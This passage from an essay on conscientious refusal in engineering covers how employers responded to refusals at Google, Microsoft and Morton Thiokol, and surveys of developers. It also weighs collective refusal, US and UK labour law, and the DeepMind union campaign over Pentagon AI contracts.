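A limit on the number of objectors makes sense for abortion clinics, where patients cannot get care if everyone on duty refuses, but less sense for design teams. If six of eight engineers independently think a product is too dangerous to release, their agreement is evidence of a problem with the product, and hiring people who are less likely to object would be a poor response.

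## How employers have responded to refusals

An employer faced with a refusal has to decide what to do about both the employee and the work. The employer can change the project, excuse her from the task while she keeps her post, transfer her to other work, give the task to somebody else, or punish her. These responses often overlap, since a company that transfers an engineer usually gives her task to a colleague. A response that suits the employee may therefore do nothing about the harm she objected to.

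Much of the evidence from ordinary workplaces is anonymous. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. Participants described all five employer responses.

| Response | What the engineer objected to | What happened to the engineer | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
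| Change the project | A rushed update to hospital software | No punishment reported | Managers reconsidered whether the update was necessary |
| Excuse the person | Any software project with a military use | Company policy let everyone decline | Not reported |
| Transfer | A project the engineer thought unethical | Moved to another project | Went on without the engineer |
| Give the task to someone else | A contract the engineer turned down | Lost the contract | The company hired someone else |
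| Punish | A feature that would wrongly deny people insurance | Reprimanded, threatened with dismissal, then quit | Not reported |

The engineer in the hospital case told his manager "you are going to have to write me up or fire me". The engineer in the insurance case had tried to compromise. His client wanted software that rounded down property coordinates, which would have made some properties ineligible for cover. He suggested that the program answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary so that somebody could check them. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, but the client told him she didn't care.

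Employers seem more willing to change a project when the change is small or serves their own interests. An objection to danger can often lead to a repair, which is rarely possible when the objection is to what the company sells. One person interviewed by Widder and colleagues reported an error in software used to simulate construction cranes, and his company investigated at once because there had recently been several serious crane accidents. Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, thought raising his concern was pointless because the only remedy was to close the business.

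### The nine engineers and the air gap

The best-known refusal in the software industry changed a project, at least for a time. Early in 2018, a group of influential engineers in Google's cloud division told their superiors that they would not build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from others on a network. Banks buy such systems too, but the engineers objected because Google needed this one to win sensitive military contracts, and they were not persuaded that the company should help the government wage war.

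The Pentagon was about to award JEDI, a cloud contract worth $10 billion or more, and Google's rivals Amazon and Microsoft already had the certificates needed to handle classified data. Without an air gap, Google might have struggled to win even part of the contract.

Google's response is known mainly from Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), which relied on four current and former employees who asked for anonymity. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another said the engineers had reduced its scope. Google declined to comment.

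Colleagues who shared their views celebrated the engineers as the "Group of Nine". Bloomberg News's sources also credited them with setting off the larger protests that led Google not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with artificial intelligence. Bloomberg reported no punishment of the nine, but its sources would not name them, so their later careers are hard to trace.

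Bloomberg noted at the time that the feature was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily find other engineers to do it. Three years later the company announced something very similar. *Introducing Google Distributed Cloud* (Gupta, 2021) described Google Distributed Cloud Hosted, which runs in a customer's own data centre and never needs to connect to Google. The Hosted version became generally available in March 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

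In April 2024 Google said that the US government had authorised the product, which it called an "air-gapped cloud solution", for Top Secret work by the Defense Department and for Secret and Top Secret work by the intelligence agencies (Palmer, *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*). Google Cloud later announced that the product could also hold the Defense Department's Secret data. By October 2026 defence and intelligence users could search text, audio and video on the system with Google's Gemini models (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*).

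Google did not mention the nine engineers in its announcements, and the product does more than the feature they refused to build. Google also had other reasons to develop it, including European governments' wish to keep control of their data. But if the product and the refused feature are broadly the same capability, Google made it generally available about five years after the engineers refused to build it.

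The nine probably caused only part of that delay. Google gave up on JEDI in 2018, and *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again* (Carpenter, 2021) credits employee protest for this. Carpenter seems to have linked a petition with some 4,000 signatures to JEDI, but Bloomberg described it as a protest against Project Maven. Whichever project the petition targeted, far more than nine people were putting pressure on the company.

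By November 2021 Google was interested in JEDI's successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said that protesters had caught Google's managers "flat-footed" three years earlier. Google later won a place on the new contract. An introductory guide from Google Cloud presents the air-gapped product as an option for defence and intelligence agencies under that contract.

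The refusal by nine Google engineers kept the company out of some military work for a few years, but the armed forces probably lost little, because they could buy isolated computing from Amazon or Microsoft. Other engineers at Google eventually did the work too, so the argument that "someone else will do it" held both within the company and across the industry. The refusal had more effect inside Google, where it started a debate that quietly transferring the nine engineers would not have.

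### Microsoft's offer of other work

In October 2018, while Microsoft was bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, its president, Brad Smith, published *Technology and the US military*. He wrote that the company would keep selling technology to the American armed forces, but acknowledged that some employees might not want to work on certain projects. Under what he called "talent mobility", he said, anyone who wanted a different project or team, "for whatever reason", could look for one with help from the human resources department.

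Under Microsoft's offer, an employee does not have to show that her conscience binds her absolutely, as she would in a German court, or even give conscience as her reason. But she has to find an open job, and Smith did not say that her manager would excuse her from the disputed task while she looked, or that the new post would match the old one in pay and rank. He wrote that the company "often" had vacancies, but that helps an objector less in a year of layoffs.

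Smith also argued that Microsoft should stay in the military market because the people who know most about technology should not withdraw from the debate over its use. His offer of transfers is in some tension with that argument, because if the employees who worry most about a weapons project all transfer, the project loses the people most likely to raise the ethical questions he wanted the company to address.

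There is little evidence of how Smith's offer has worked since, and the most specific comes from critics. In February 2019 a group of Microsoft employees published an open letter asking the company to cancel a contract to supply the US Army with HoloLens headsets, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view. Microsoft kept the contract. The employees also complained that the offer was little use to people who did not know how the company would use their work. Some engineers had helped develop HoloLens before the Army contract existed, expecting architects and car designers to use it.

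The letter identifies a weakness in the policy, since an employee can't ask to leave a project if she learns its purpose only after finishing it. The letter does not show how many employees asked to move, how many succeeded, or what happened to their careers. Smith's statement did not include a promise to publish such figures, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the policy.

Many organisations will reassign someone who objects to a project, says Rob Howard, a software developer for 20 years who now runs an AI education company, in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). He adds that this won't help a person who objects to the company's whole business. In June 2026 a Google director chose to leave over the company's new AI contracts with the Pentagon. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) calls that decision "unavoidable".

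The participant in Widder and colleagues' survey who got a transfer said that seniority and the many other projects available made it easier. A junior programmer at a start-up with one product has neither advantage. Excusing someone from a task can be simpler, because she keeps her post and a colleague takes over one piece of work. The Glasgow hospital did this informally for its two Catholic midwives for years before they went to court. This arrangement should suit engineers who object to a single review or signature.

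A standing policy like the one in the table goes further than Microsoft's offer because employees can refuse work without first finding another job or persuading a sympathetic manager. The respondent who described the policy did not say how many people used it, and even under a good policy a manager might quietly prefer to promote employees who never use it.

### Allan McDonald's signature

When the engineer Allan McDonald refused a task, his employer gave it to someone else and later punished him for something different. McDonald directed the booster rocket project at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters for NASA. On 27 January 1986 he was at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where he was supposed to sign the company's approval for the launch of Challenger the next morning.

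That afternoon Bob Ebeling, a colleague at the plant in Utah, called McDonald to say that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The company's engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept burning gas inside the booster joints. McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had asked Ebeling to involve the vice president for engineering, because he wanted engineers, not programme managers, to decide what temperature was safe. He also alerted NASA, which arranged a telephone conference for that evening.

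The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any previous launch. NASA officials challenged this, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to confer in private. About half an hour later, they approved the launch. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2021), McDonald said afterwards that contractors normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that NASA now seemed to want proof that it would fail.

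NASA asked for the approval in writing, and McDonald refused to sign. He was worried about the cold seals, possible ice damage to the shuttle's heat tiles, and rough seas that would make it hard to recover the boosters, as he explained in Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021). His supervisor, the vice president Joe Kilminster, signed instead. Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven astronauts.

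The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first written recommendation, or that its engineers still objected after their managers changed position. It thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. A rule like Ontario's, which requires employers to inform the second worker, would not have helped, because Kilminster already knew why McDonald had refused. The people above Kilminster needed the information. When someone else signs an approval that an employee refused to sign, the employer should send a note of the refusal with the new signature.

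Twelve days after the Challenger accident, a NASA official said at a closed hearing that Thiokol had had some concerns but had approved the launch. McDonald, who was sitting at the back, stood up and told the commission that the company had advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Thiokol then demoted him to what Chapman University's *Engineer who tried to stop Challenger launch donates papers to Chapman* (2016) calls a "non-job job".

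The company's chairman told a House committee that June that the move was meant to avoid friction with NASA, not to punish anyone. Members of Congress were unconvinced at first, and Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. The company gave way, promoting McDonald to vice president and putting him in charge of redesigning the joints. Chapman University says an act of Congress reinstated him, but Michigan Public says the threat was enough. McDonald had expected to lose his job, and the Press Herald quotes him as saying that the commission and Congress had saved it. He stayed at Thiokol until 2001.

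Thiokol demoted the engineer after he testified to the commission, although people often describe the demotion as punishment for his refusal to sign. The company may have tolerated the refusal because somebody else signed that evening and the refusal did it no harm. His testimony was harder to tolerate. Nobody can say how the managers would have treated him if Challenger had landed safely and he had looked overcautious.

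### Dismissals for protest

Other well-known dismissals followed protests rather than the refusal of a task. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and dismissed more in the following days. The protesters opposed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had obstructed colleagues, while the organisers said some of those dismissed had taken no part in the sit-ins. In August 2025 Microsoft dismissed four employees over protests against its business with the Israeli military, including a sit-in in Brad Smith's office.

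Protest and refusal of assigned work can occur separately, and employers have different reasons for punishing them. A company that dismisses an employee for occupying an office can say that it would have done so whatever the protest was about. It cannot use this defense if the employee stayed at her desk and only declined to write one piece of software. Even in a protest case the defense may be a pretext, so it matters whether the company treats similar disruption over other subjects in the same way.

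An employee's words do not always show whether he was dismissed for refusing work or for disruptive conduct. In March 2024 Google dismissed a cloud engineer who interrupted a company executive at a conference in New York, shouting that he refused to build technology for genocide or surveillance. The company said it dismissed him for disrupting the event. The outcome might have been different if he had said the same words privately to his manager about a task he had been given, although American law would probably not have required Google to treat him differently.

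*A New Digital Divide* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reasonably cites protests at Google and Microsoft as signs that ethical conflict is common in technology companies. However, the protests provide little evidence of how those companies treat an employee who declines an assignment. Court cases such as those of the deckhand Michael Hauck and the German doctors are a better source on how employers punish such refusals.

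### How often engineers refuse

Nobody seems to have measured how often engineers refuse assigned work. Widder and colleagues recruited participants through Twitter, programming forums and a developer meetup, and people with a story to tell were more likely to answer. Military uses were the most frequent concern, raised by 17 of the 115 respondents, but the researchers warned that their results could not show how common any concern was in the profession.

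Miklian and Hoelscher used a hypothetical question to estimate how often software developers would refuse work. In mid-2024 they had a polling firm ask 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. About 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. More than half said they had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company.

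Many security tools could help someone to spy on citizens, and a developer may honestly think that building one is acceptable. The survey therefore does not quite show that three-quarters of developers would act against their consciences, although IT Brew wrote that most would "turn a blind eye". The 26% figure is too high as an estimate of refusals, because it includes people who would complain to a senior manager and might then do the work. The sample was also not random.

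An older Swiss survey had very different results. In 2020, more than 63% of its participants said they would refuse morally questionable work, and only about 1% said they would do any job, according to swissmadesoftware's *ethics & technology trends*. National differences may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably explains more. People can easily promise to refuse "morally questionable" work when the question doesn't name a task or mention pressure from an employer. Neither survey measured what participants actually did.

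Money is the obstacle engineers mention most readily. Some of Widder and colleagues' participants had families to support or feared they could not pay their bills. Those who had acted on their concerns often had savings, few debts or parents who would help, and one had recently inherited life insurance money. High pay can also discourage refusal. Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers with very large salaries will overlook a lot, and that others now fear they could not find another job.

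Immigrants on employer-sponsored visas face a greater risk, because they may have to leave the country within weeks of losing the job. Engineers also worry about references. A formal ban on dismissal would not have protected one participant, who worked in international aid. When he raised an ethical concern with a director, the director told him that he could not be fired but that his career in that small sector was more or less over.

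Friendly workplaces can make refusing harder as well as easier. Some participants said they could speak up because they trusted their managers, but others found it awkward to object because their boss was so pleasant. One thought working remotely had helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion. These are individual accounts, though the factory workers Garry Gray observed were also reluctant to confront anyone.

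More recent interviews suggest that practitioners judge one another gently for not refusing work. In *Charting the Moral Universe* (2026), which concerns people who design charts and other data visualisations, one participant would not tell anyone to turn down work they needed "to put food on the table", and advised doing the job as honestly and objectively as possible. This is humane advice for a misleading chart, where honest work may remove the problem, but it would not help someone assigned to a weapon that works as intended.

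Some engineers disobey without saying so. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents deliberately wrote a poor program for getting past spam filters, and another pretended to complete a task. The researchers count such acts as a form of refusal, but they are evasion under the definition used for Engineer Y. If fear makes evasion common, a company may hear very few objections and wrongly conclude that its staff have none.

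### Which refusals become public

Informal accommodations of refusals rarely become public. A manager who swaps two programmers' assignments has no reason to announce it, and the programmer who objected may not want her next employer to know. The public learned of the nine Google engineers' refusal only because people talked to a reporter. Court reports also underrepresent informal accommodations.

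Surveys can uncover only some of the hidden cases. *Who Speaks for Ethics* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, warns that confidentiality agreements and fear of repercussions may limit what people report. The cases that reach the press also come mostly from very large technology companies, but only one of Widder and colleagues' 21 interviewees worked for one at the time.

This bias probably makes employers look harsher than they are towards an individual employee with a single objection. But an unreported refusal did not necessarily end well, since quiet punishments also go unreported. A company can pass over a refuser for promotion instead of dismissing her, and she may never be able to prove why. Many other objectors say nothing and do the work.

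Companies could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. They could record how many employees ask to avoid a task, how many of those requests they grant, and how the pay and rank of those who asked compare with their colleagues' two years later. They could publish the totals without naming anyone, although a small firm might have too few cases to keep the employees anonymous.

### Do transfers only move the work?

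Critics can say that transferring an objector gives the work to someone with fewer objections and leaves the harm unchanged. The engineer in Widder and colleagues' survey who got a transfer more or less agreed, saying "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." The person who turned down a contract and saw the company hire someone else wished he had accepted it and done a bad job. Google's air-gapped cloud is a larger example of refused work going ahead, if it is the same capability that the nine refused to build.

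The criticism that a transfer does not stop the project is often correct, especially when the task is routine and the objection rests on conscience alone. It is weaker as a criticism of the person who moves. She no longer takes part in the work, which matters a good deal if Kutz or Williams is right, and her realistic alternative was often to comply or resign, neither of which would have stopped the project. Resigning does sometimes stop a project. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees was the only competent software developer on his project and doubted that it had survived his departure, and another heard that the client had cancelled after he left. A transfer could have the same effect when skills are that scarce, but a transferred employee still works nearby, and her manager can ask her to help.

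Transfers can also make a project more dangerous. In a hypothetical design team, three members would report a serious fault if they noticed it, and each has a 40% chance of noticing it. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If two transfer out because they are uneasy about the project, and their replacements would keep quiet, the chance falls to 40%. A similar drop is likely wherever the people who ask to leave are also the ones who look hardest for faults.

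A company can reduce this risk by sending the departing engineer's handover note to somebody with the authority to stop the work, as well as to her replacement. It could also let her keep reviewing the project's safety without building any of it. A pacifist would probably decline, since she objects to the weapon even if it is safe for its crew. For an engineer who thinks a wing will break, staying on as a reviewer may be better than leaving the project entirely, because she can keep looking for the fault.

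## Refusing as a group

A company can usually replace one engineer who refuses a task. Replacing or punishing most of a team is harder, so a collective refusal may stop work that a lone refusal would only delay. But it also puts pressure on colleagues who disagree and can turn a matter of conscience into a campaign over company policy.

### What numbers change

In the earlier example, a faulty design would cause ten expected deaths. Suppose one engineer refuses to complete it, and five colleagues could take over, each with an even chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, so her refusal averts only about 0.3 expected deaths. The table shows how this changes if colleagues join her.

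| Colleagues who join her | Possible substitutes left | Chance that someone completes the design | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 97% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 94% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

Each new refuser doubles the effect, so the first one has good reason to talk to her colleagues before she acts. The last row overstates the effect at most companies, because they can hire from outside. The calculation also treats the colleagues' decisions as independent, although a respected engineer's refusal may well make others reluctant to do the work.

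The number of refusers matters less than their share of the people who could do the work. If fifty people in the sales department sign a refusal, the company has just as many people who could do the work as before, though the signatories might put pressure on it by threatening to resign.

Dismissing one engineer out of twelve delays a project, but dismissing nine may end it. Employers do not always consider this. In an American case from 1959, a company president dismissed seven of the eight machinists on a shift within an hour of hearing that they had walked out.

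A group's judgement is better evidence of danger than one person's only if its members reached it separately. Six engineers who sign a colleague's letter may have relied on her analysis, in which case their signatures add little evidence.

### What acting together costs

An engineer who thinks a project is acceptable may find it hard to say so when most of her team has refused to work on it. If she does the work, her colleagues may treat her as a strike-breaker. If she joins them to keep the peace, she gives up the individual judgement that conscientious refusal is meant to protect. Joining is also far riskier for a junior colleague on an employer-sponsored visa than for a senior researcher with savings.

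Someone who refuses only out of loyalty to her colleagues does not meet the definition of conscientious refusal, because she doesn't think the task itself is wrong. This could matter in German courts, where judges ask each employee to explain what her conscience forbids. A shared letter may not do that for everyone who signed it. Organisers can reduce both problems by holding secret votes and asking each refuser to write down her own reasons.

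A group is also more likely than an individual to ask for a change of policy. A transfer can satisfy a pacifist who wants to avoid weapons work, but not a group that wants its company to leave the weapons business. A refusal that seeks a change of policy starts to resemble what Rawls calls civil disobedience. A manager who would readily excuse one person may resist if he thinks the request is the first step in a campaign. But if a group asks only for personal exemptions, the company may grant them all and carry on with the project.

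### The Göttingen physicists and the missile-defence pledge

In April 1957, eighteen leading West German nuclear physicists, among them Otto Hahn, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, published the Göttingen declaration. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the new West German army and had just described them as little more than a development of artillery. The physicists replied that a single such weapon could destroy a small city. They urged the country to renounce nuclear weapons and said none of the signatories would take part in making, testing or using them. They were willing to keep working on civilian nuclear energy.

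Within a week Adenauer met several of the signatories, and the government confirmed that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons of its own. This was a small concession, because the country had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make them. His party won an absolute majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament approved equipping the army to deliver nuclear weapons. The warheads stayed in American custody. The government could therefore get most of what it wanted without the physicists, although the declaration helped start a large protest movement and made a purely German bomb even less likely.

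The physicists refused in advance, since nobody had assigned them weapons work. They were also famous, and most held secure posts. Their refusal carried weight because the eighteen of them made up a large share of the country's senior nuclear experts.

The American pledge of the 1980s had far more signatures. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, often called Star Wars, was meant to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, and its managers offered research money to universities. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept this money. They thought a reliable shield was not feasible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race. They also feared that politicians would take academic participation as a scientific endorsement. By the organisers' count, about 6,500 scientists and graduate students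 had signed by the spring of 1986, including more than half the professors in the twenty leading physics departments.

The programme's managers said they still had more applications than they could fund. Universities did only a small part of the work anyway, and companies and government laboratories did most of the rest. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan requested, but it had other reasons to be sceptical, including a 1987 American Physical Society study that found beam weapons needed at least another decade of research. The programme kept its name until 1993. The pledge probably failed as a boycott, but it showed politicians how many physicists doubted the plan.

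Signing was fairly safe for a tenured professor, who would lose a possible grant but not her salary. Graduate students took a larger risk, because a supervisor's grants might pay for their research. Company employees have more to lose than either, so they need to know whether the law protects them when they act together.

### Concerted activity in the United States

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. An employer may not dismiss people for it, even where employment is at will. The Act does not cover supervisors, so it may not protect a senior researcher who directs other people's work.

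The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962) concerned eight machinists who had no union and worked in an uninsulated shop in Baltimore. On 5 January 1959 the temperature outside fell to 11°F (−12°C), and the main furnace had broken down overnight. Their foreman saw them huddled together and remarked to one of them that if they "had any guts at all, they would go home". Seven left a few minutes after the starting buzzer, but the foreman persuaded the eighth to stay. The company dismissed the seven for leaving without permission.

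The justices upheld an order to reinstate them with back pay. The men had not made a specific demand before they left, but the Court said that the Act did not require one, particularly from workers with nobody to speak for them. It also said that the men had a labour dispute whether or not they had acted wisely. The walkout may have been unnecessary, since the company was already trying to repair the furnace. The company could not avoid the Act through a rule that nobody might leave without the foreman's permission.

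This standard is much easier to meet than the one in *Whirlpool*, where workers had to show a reasonable fear of death or serious injury. The machinists had to show only that they were cold and had acted together. But the Court said the Act does not protect some kinds of group action, including action that is violent, unlawful, in breach of contract, or so disloyal to the employer that it is "indefensible".

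One person's refusal can count as group action if it relies on a right that a group has won. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the dismissal of James Brown, who drove a rubbish truck in Detroit. In May 1979, a truck with faulty brakes nearly hit his. Two days later his truck broke down, and he refused when a supervisor told him to drive the one with the faulty brakes. A second supervisor said that half the trucks had problems, and Brown asked whether the supervisor was going to "put the garbage ahead of the safety of the men".

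The union's agreement with the company said that drivers could refuse unsafe vehicles "unless such refusal is unjustified". Brown did not mention the agreement, and his union declined to pursue his grievance. The justices held, by five votes to four, that he had still engaged in concerted activity, because a person who honestly and reasonably invokes a collective agreement is continuing what his colleagues began when they negotiated it. Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that this turned a private contract dispute into a matter for the labour board. The majority did not decide whether the refusal was also protected, since an agreement may limit how employees enforce their rights, as many do with a no-strike clause.

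Kenneth Prill also refused to drive an unsafe truck, after reporting it to a state commission in Tennessee, but he had no collective agreement. The NLRB, the board that enforces the Act, held the same year that because he had acted alone, his employer could dismiss him. According to a Justice Department brief, an appeal court told the board that the Act did not require such a narrow reading. In 1986 the board kept its rule against Prill but made clear that the Act protects an employee who tries to start group action. An American engineer without a union is therefore usually safer if she raises her objection with colleagues, and speaks for several of them, before she refuses any work.

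### Does the law cover objections to how a product is used?

The machinists and Brown objected to their own working conditions. An engineer who objects to what a customer will do with her software has a harder case, because the Act protects employees who try to improve their situation as employees. The Supreme Court has read this fairly broadly, and in 1978 it protected workers who distributed leaflets about the minimum wage and a proposed state constitutional amendment. But it also said an activity's link to employees' interests can become too weak for the Act to protect it.

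Google has argued that its choice of clients falls outside the Act, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google says its employees have no legal right to protest contract decisions*. In 2019 three of its software engineers helped to write a petition asking the company not to sell cloud services to the US border agency, and Google later dismissed them. The labour board issued a complaint in December 2020 over Google's treatment of other activists, and the board's lawyers later added these three to the case. The lawyers were willing to argue that the Act protected the engineers, but a complaint is only an accusation, and the dispute did not establish that it did.

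Employees who bring such claims try to connect the product to their jobs. Google workers dismissed after the 2024 sit-ins over the company's Israeli contract said their protest was "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work", according to Data Center Knowledge's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board*. The connection seems strongest when employees object to their own assignments. Engineers who joined a company to improve search and now have to write targeting software can say their duties have changed. People who work on something else and want the company to drop a customer will find that argument harder to make.

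Conscientious refusers would choose a partial strike, in which employees stay at work and on the payroll but refuse some of their duties. American courts and the labour board generally do not protect this form of action. In a 1946 case, employees of the retailer Montgomery Ward in Kansas City did their normal work but would not process orders from a Chicago store where workers were on strike. A federal appeal court held that they could not choose which tasks to do. Engineers who together decline one military project but continue their other work could be unprotected for the same reason, though they might be protected if they all walked out. An agreement like Brown's avoids this problem by including the right to refuse in the terms of employment.

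Publicly criticising the product is also risky. In the Supreme Court's main case on disloyalty, from 1953, television technicians in a dispute with their North Carolina station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Court let the station dismiss them. Engineers who criticise a weapon in public should therefore explain how their complaint relates to their own work.

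### Industrial action in Britain

British law protects industrial action mainly by preventing employers from suing the union that organises it. To qualify, the union must hold a ballot and give notice, and the action must be part of a trade dispute. This is a dispute between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms of employment, the allocation of work, or discipline. Purely political strikes are not protected. If the action meets these rules, dismissing an employee for taking part is generally unfair.

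In 1977 a union of BBC technicians threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held in *BBC v. Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute and granted an injunction. But Lord Denning, the presiding judge, suggested that it might have been a trade dispute if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. In 1982 Lord Cross rejected that idea in the House of Lords, saying that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by demanding a contract term about it.

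A later decision is more helpful to refusers. Teachers at an English school refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom the governors had reinstated, and he sued their union. In 2003 the House of Lords held that the teachers had a trade dispute, because they disagreed with their employer about what work they had to do. On this reasoning, engineers who strike because they do not want to build a military system themselves would probably have a trade dispute. A strike to make the company cancel its contracts with a foreign army would look much more like *Hearn*.

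British employees who refuse work together without a union's backing can end up worse off than those who refuse alone. An engineer dismissed for refusing alone can claim unfair dismissal if she has worked for her employer long enough. If several engineers refuse together, a tribunal may decide that they were taking industrial action. If some of them belong to a union that has not authorised the action, it is unofficial, and anyone dismissed while taking part generally loses the right to claim unfair dismissal.

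### From Project Maven to the DeepMind union

Google employees have protested against military work several times, with mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, and several resigned. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse in 2019 and published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Most of the signatories did not work on Maven, so this was largely a campaign over policy, and the nine engineers who would not build the air gap are a clearer case of refusal.

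The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. Computer Weekly reports that the US military has since used it for targeting in the war with Iran.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. A worker at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, wrote in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that several hundred employees signed a petition against the change and the company ignored it. In April 2026 news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and a DeepMind researcher later put the number at around a thousand.

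Google signed the agreement at the end of the month. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it lets the military use Google's models for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that the military should not use them for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said these limits were not enforceable. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, said Google could not veto particular uses and had promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request.

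Union members at DeepMind's London office had already voted in April on whether to seek recognition, while Google was reportedly preparing the deal, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) said 98% of them were in favor. Recognition would oblige Google to negotiate with the union on behalf of about 1,000 staff. Only CWU members could vote, so the figure does not cover the rest of the office.

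On 5 May the workers wrote to management asking it to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists what they wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the old pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics body
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds

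The first three would change company policy, and only the last is about conscience. Google could grant the last one without giving up any contract. It would also help a researcher who lost the argument over policy, and it is close to the contract term that Lord Denning had in mind.

The campaign's plans also included "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Such a strike might not be conscientious refusal, because most people who improve Gemini think the work is worthwhile and would be withholding it to pressure the company. But Google also supplies the model to the Pentagon, so a researcher could sincerely say that improving Gemini contributes to military uses she thinks are wrong. If that were her reason, it would be hard to explain why she would end her strike when Google made concessions on other subjects.

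Google turned down the request for recognition in a letter of 19 May but offered to meet the unions through Acas, a public body that helps settle workplace disputes. According to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson described the request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday". In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union welcomed the talks and repeated its demand for a "right of moral refusal". Google's offer opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend. If talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition, according to Muvija M's *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

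In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been active in the union drive, resigned over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). By 1 December the London staff, now about 1,200 people, were preparing to vote on whether the union should represent them. Liguori said they were not close to a strike (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*).

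Even if the union wins recognition, staff may not gain the right to refuse work. Google argues that they can bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays, not which projects they work on. This is largely correct as a description of the legal minimum, because recognition ordered under British law covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree on more. But the law on strikes uses the wider definition of a trade dispute. The union could therefore ask for a right to refuse and hold a ballot on industrial action if Google said no, although it could not legally force Google to negotiate about it.

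### Why staff leverage may have fallen

Current and former employees said they had less influence than in 2018, and gave several reasons. Layoffs and cost-cutting have made people more afraid for their jobs. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said Google had learned from that protest and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement because the company never clearly announced it.

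Google's competitors have also changed their position. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google's managers could see that they might lose far more than one contract if they gave in to their staff, a risk they had not faced over Maven.

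Work on Gemini is harder to refuse than work on Maven was. Maven was a separate project with its own engineers and an end date, and Google could satisfy the protesters by not renewing the contract. Gemini is a general product that thousands of people improve for all its users. A researcher can refuse to adjust a safety filter for the Pentagon, but few employees will receive such an assignment, and the rest have no specific task to decline.

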